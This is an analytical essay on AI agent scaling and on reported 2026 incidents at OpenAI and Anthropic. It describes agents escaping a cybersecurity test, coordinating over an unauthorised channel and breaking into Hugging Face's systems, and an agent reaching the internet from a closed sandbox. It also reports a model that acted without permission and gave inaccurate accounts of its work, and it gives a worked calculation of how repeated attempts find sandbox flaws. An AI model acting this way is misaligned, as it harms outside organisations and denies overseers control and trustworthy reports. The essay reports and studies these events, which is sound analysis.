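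Changing the model and the harness one at a time is more informative than arguing about what to call the system. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, a newer model, Astra, raised the score from 30% to 63% between July and September. Running Astra with a different harness added another 37 points, bringing the score to 99.9%. Neither improvement would have been enough alone, because no harness could have got that score from a model that understood nothing. This supports the claim that scale alone is not enough, but it also makes LLMs look like a good foundation.

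### Ten thousand agents

Adding agents looks like the easiest way to keep scaling. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used around 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. Naam objects that we can't tell from this number how much the extra agents contributed.

Forecasts of runaway AI progress depend on that contribution. Naam cites one model in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and another in which doubling the research effort makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. He contrasts these with diminishing returns, in which output grows as the number of agents raised to a power below 1. The following table applies each pattern to 10,000 agents:

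| Pattern | Output compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Each doubling multiplies output by 2.6 | about 330,000 times |
| Output is proportional to the number of agents | 10,000 times |
| Power of 0.5 | 100 times |
| Power of 0.2 | 6.3 times |
| Power of 0.1 | 2.5 times |

According to Naam, the clearest experiments with larger teams of agents show even weaker returns on hard problems. The gains are either roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in agents adds about the same amount, or they flatten sooner. He thinks extra agents are more useful for finishing many problems quickly than for solving harder ones.

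The pass@k formula may explain why. If agents work independently and each has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem, at least one of a hundred agents will succeed about 10% of the time. With a thousand agents the figure is 63%, and with ten thousand it is close to 100%, so further agents add almost nothing. If each agent's chance is one in a billion, ten thousand agents succeed about once in 100,000 runs. When problems vary widely in difficulty, each tenfold increase in agents therefore brings roughly one more band of problems within reach, those that a single agent is about a tenth as likely to solve.

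Real agents can do better than this by sharing partial results, as they did on Fermat's Last Theorem, or worse by copying one another's mistakes. Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like and expects to revise his view. One success with 10,000 agents does not contradict him, because nobody has reported how 1,000 would have done.

Noah Smith, who publishes Noahpinion, is not sure how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving so steadily. A better model raises each agent's chance of success, so its agents can sometimes solve a problem that no affordable number of weaker agents would have solved. If Naam is right about the returns, developers will have to keep improving the model itself to solve harder problems.

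## OpenAI's safety failures and how rivals responded (2026)

OpenAI had told its 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. In July 2026, without anyone having planned it, a smaller group of its agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Over the next three months, OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model it had been about to release. Rivals could learn from this about the problem of models doing too much, whereas Orion and GPT-5 might have taught them about models doing too little.

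### From Hugging Face to GPT-6.2

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". METR figures in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) show that about 1,200 agents communicated over a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the break-in. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 1* that OpenAI had lowered the model's cyber safeguards for the test, left it unsupervised and taken a week to notice.

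OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and published a technical report in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff had missed several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. According to the security news site CyberScoop, OpenAI's technical report called the breach a failure of alignment (making models act as people intend) as much as of security, and traced the behaviour back to May.

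On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. It cited the break-in and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold for cyber risk in the company's safety rules. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

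The second pause came after an agent in training, which should have had no internet access, reached a public chatbot on 20 September. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's August rules told staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If this was a top-priority alert, staff stopped the run late. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

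OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in that incident, because of how it behaved in internal tests. It was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, and it gave less accurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

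OpenAI released a successor, the same kind of model, within about two months. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it is also the company's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access and says its new requirements slow its releases (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

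### Why persistence is dangerous

OpenAI explains part of the problem in a post on models built for long tasks. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. A newer model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's example comes from a test in which the newer model found a significantly better way to train a small language model.

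The pass@k formula shows why repeated attempts matter. Suppose that a sandbox has one flaw and that each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. A model that gives up after one attempt finds the flaw 0.01% of the time. A model that makes 1,000 independent attempts finds it

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

of the time. If 1,200 agents make ten attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%, and that agent can tell the others. These numbers are invented, but they show how a sandbox that held one generation of models could fail with the next, even if nobody had weakened it.

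Jain described a related trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before finishing a difficult task. But a model that keeps working past obstacles may also bypass a limit that someone set on purpose.

The break-in, unlike Orion's shortcomings, was a failure of control, and it required considerable skill. But it is only weak evidence that LLMs lead to AGI. An attack on a computer system either works or doesn't, so hacking is one of the checkable tasks that suit RL. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults are some evidence that LLMs don't lead to AGI, because knowing when to ask permission is part of doing most jobs well, and the stronger model was worse at it.

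### What the sceptics say

In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, a Fortune interview published on 1 October, LeCun calls the incidents "totally preventable" and blames poor design and human oversight. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, but their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

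OpenAI's own report supports much of this, since staff missed warnings and the sandbox failed, but "totally preventable" is harder to defend. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its strengthened defences, and they found unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws and says it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found further weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the fixes (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A better sandbox also wouldn't stop a model from misreporting its work to its user.

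LeCun told reporters in Seoul on 12 October that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that, outside maths and software, it only reproduces existing knowledge (inews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, 2026). The software exception is important because breaking into computers is largely a software skill.

刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that some other sceptics online dismissed the August pause as fashionable marketing. Others asked whether labs would start blaming safety whenever a training run went badly, which outsiders would struggle to detect. The timing gave them some reason for suspicion. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed.

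The break-in is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt. Hugging Face published its own account, and OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI also says its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the models it monitors. It is more reasonable to suspect a publicity motive with GPT-6.1 Astra, because almost all the public evidence about that model comes from OpenAI. But the company said the model had become worse at following limits and at reporting its own work, which it would be unlikely to invent to impress customers.

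Some of OpenAI's safety staff thought it was doing too little about safety. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on its safety team, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

### Anthropic slows its next model

The clearest effect of OpenAI's incident on people at other labs was an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies signed it in July, partly in response to the break-in, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. The letter warned that companies were close to automating AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and the signatories included Amodei, Sutskever and Google DeepMind's Shane Legg. Altman had not signed when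 Mowshowitz wrote, but was making a similar case in Washington.

In July Anthropic also disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during safety tests. In early August the UK AI Security Institute reported that new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. So when Anthropic paused some of its riskier training that summer and Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, he had his own company's failures to learn from as well as OpenAI's, and he knew his own company's better.

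On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. "This delay was not caused by any safety incidents," he wrote, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He said Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before it trained the next generation. The company continued smaller research projects and moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to safety and security work, where more than 100 other employees were to join them.

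Amodei had a reason to play down incidents, since Anthropic had listed its shares only 11 days earlier. But his explanation fits the other measure he announced. In response to AI speeding up its own development, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the shorter wait to pressure from competitors and investors.

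These delays are short compared with the pace of progress. If the length of task that models can complete doubles about every four months, or 122 days, then in d days it grows by a factor of 2^(d/122):

| Delay | Length | Normal growth in that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause after the September incident | 11 days | 6% |
| OpenAI's RL pause in the summer | 14 days | 8% |
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps build the next | 14 days | 8% |
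| Anthropic's pretraining delay | at least 42 days | at least 27% |
| The wait Amodei recommended | 60 to 90 days | 41 to 67% |

The real cost was probably smaller, because other work continued during each delay.

Federal law did not force Anthropic to delay its model. Amodei was asking for more regulation, including mandatory audits and a regulator that could ban the release of dangerous models, because he thought voluntary measures were not enough. He may have hoped to shape rules he expected anyway, and LeCun suspects something like this. According to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, LeCun worries more about regulatory capture, in which big companies influence rules in ways that keep out smaller ones, than about human extinction.

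### Google DeepMind and Meta

Hassabis backed Amodei's September call. The summer's best-known incidents involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so Google's own failures are a less likely explanation for his position. His concern also predated the break-in. In 2023 he, Altman and Amodei all signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The incidents may have persuaded him that it was time to act, but there is no direct evidence of this. He could also support a slower pace without giving anything up, as long as his competitors slowed down too.

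Zuckerberg doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. A company can hold back one model and still object to an industry-wide limit. Meta had spent more than a year trying to catch up, and such a limit might have left it behind. PYMNTS had already contrasted the two companies in its August headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI's trouble may have made Meta more careful with Muse, but Meta's own concerns about the model are enough to explain the delay.

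Government pressure is hard to separate from the incidents for either company, because officials were reacting to the same events. Bessent's criticism of OpenAI's management gave other companies a reason to look careful but no reason to doubt the technology.

### Did anyone leave language models because of this?

No lab appears to have cited these events as a reason to abandon LLMs. Of the four possible lessons, Anthropic and Google chose slowing down, or at least calling for it. Their proposals, and OpenAI's, assume that the method is powerful. In September Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns until labs shared safety standards, and he later published OpenAI's loss data as a step towards a common limit. Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

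LeCun runs a company that is trying to replace LLMs, so he had the most to gain from saying that the incidents discredited them, but he blamed bad engineering. In June, before the break-in, he had explained why he was building something else, and safety was not among his reasons. He said that Silicon Valley had become "LLM-pilled" and that better language models might be one path forward but "kind of a slow way" (Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, 2026), which is a milder judgment than "dead end".

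Abandoning LLMs might not have solved the problem either. OpenAI's first pause was in RL, which can teach a model to ignore limits that nobody wrote into the reward. Silver's company plans to rely on RL even more heavily and to train without human text, which Marblestone thinks may make language models safer.
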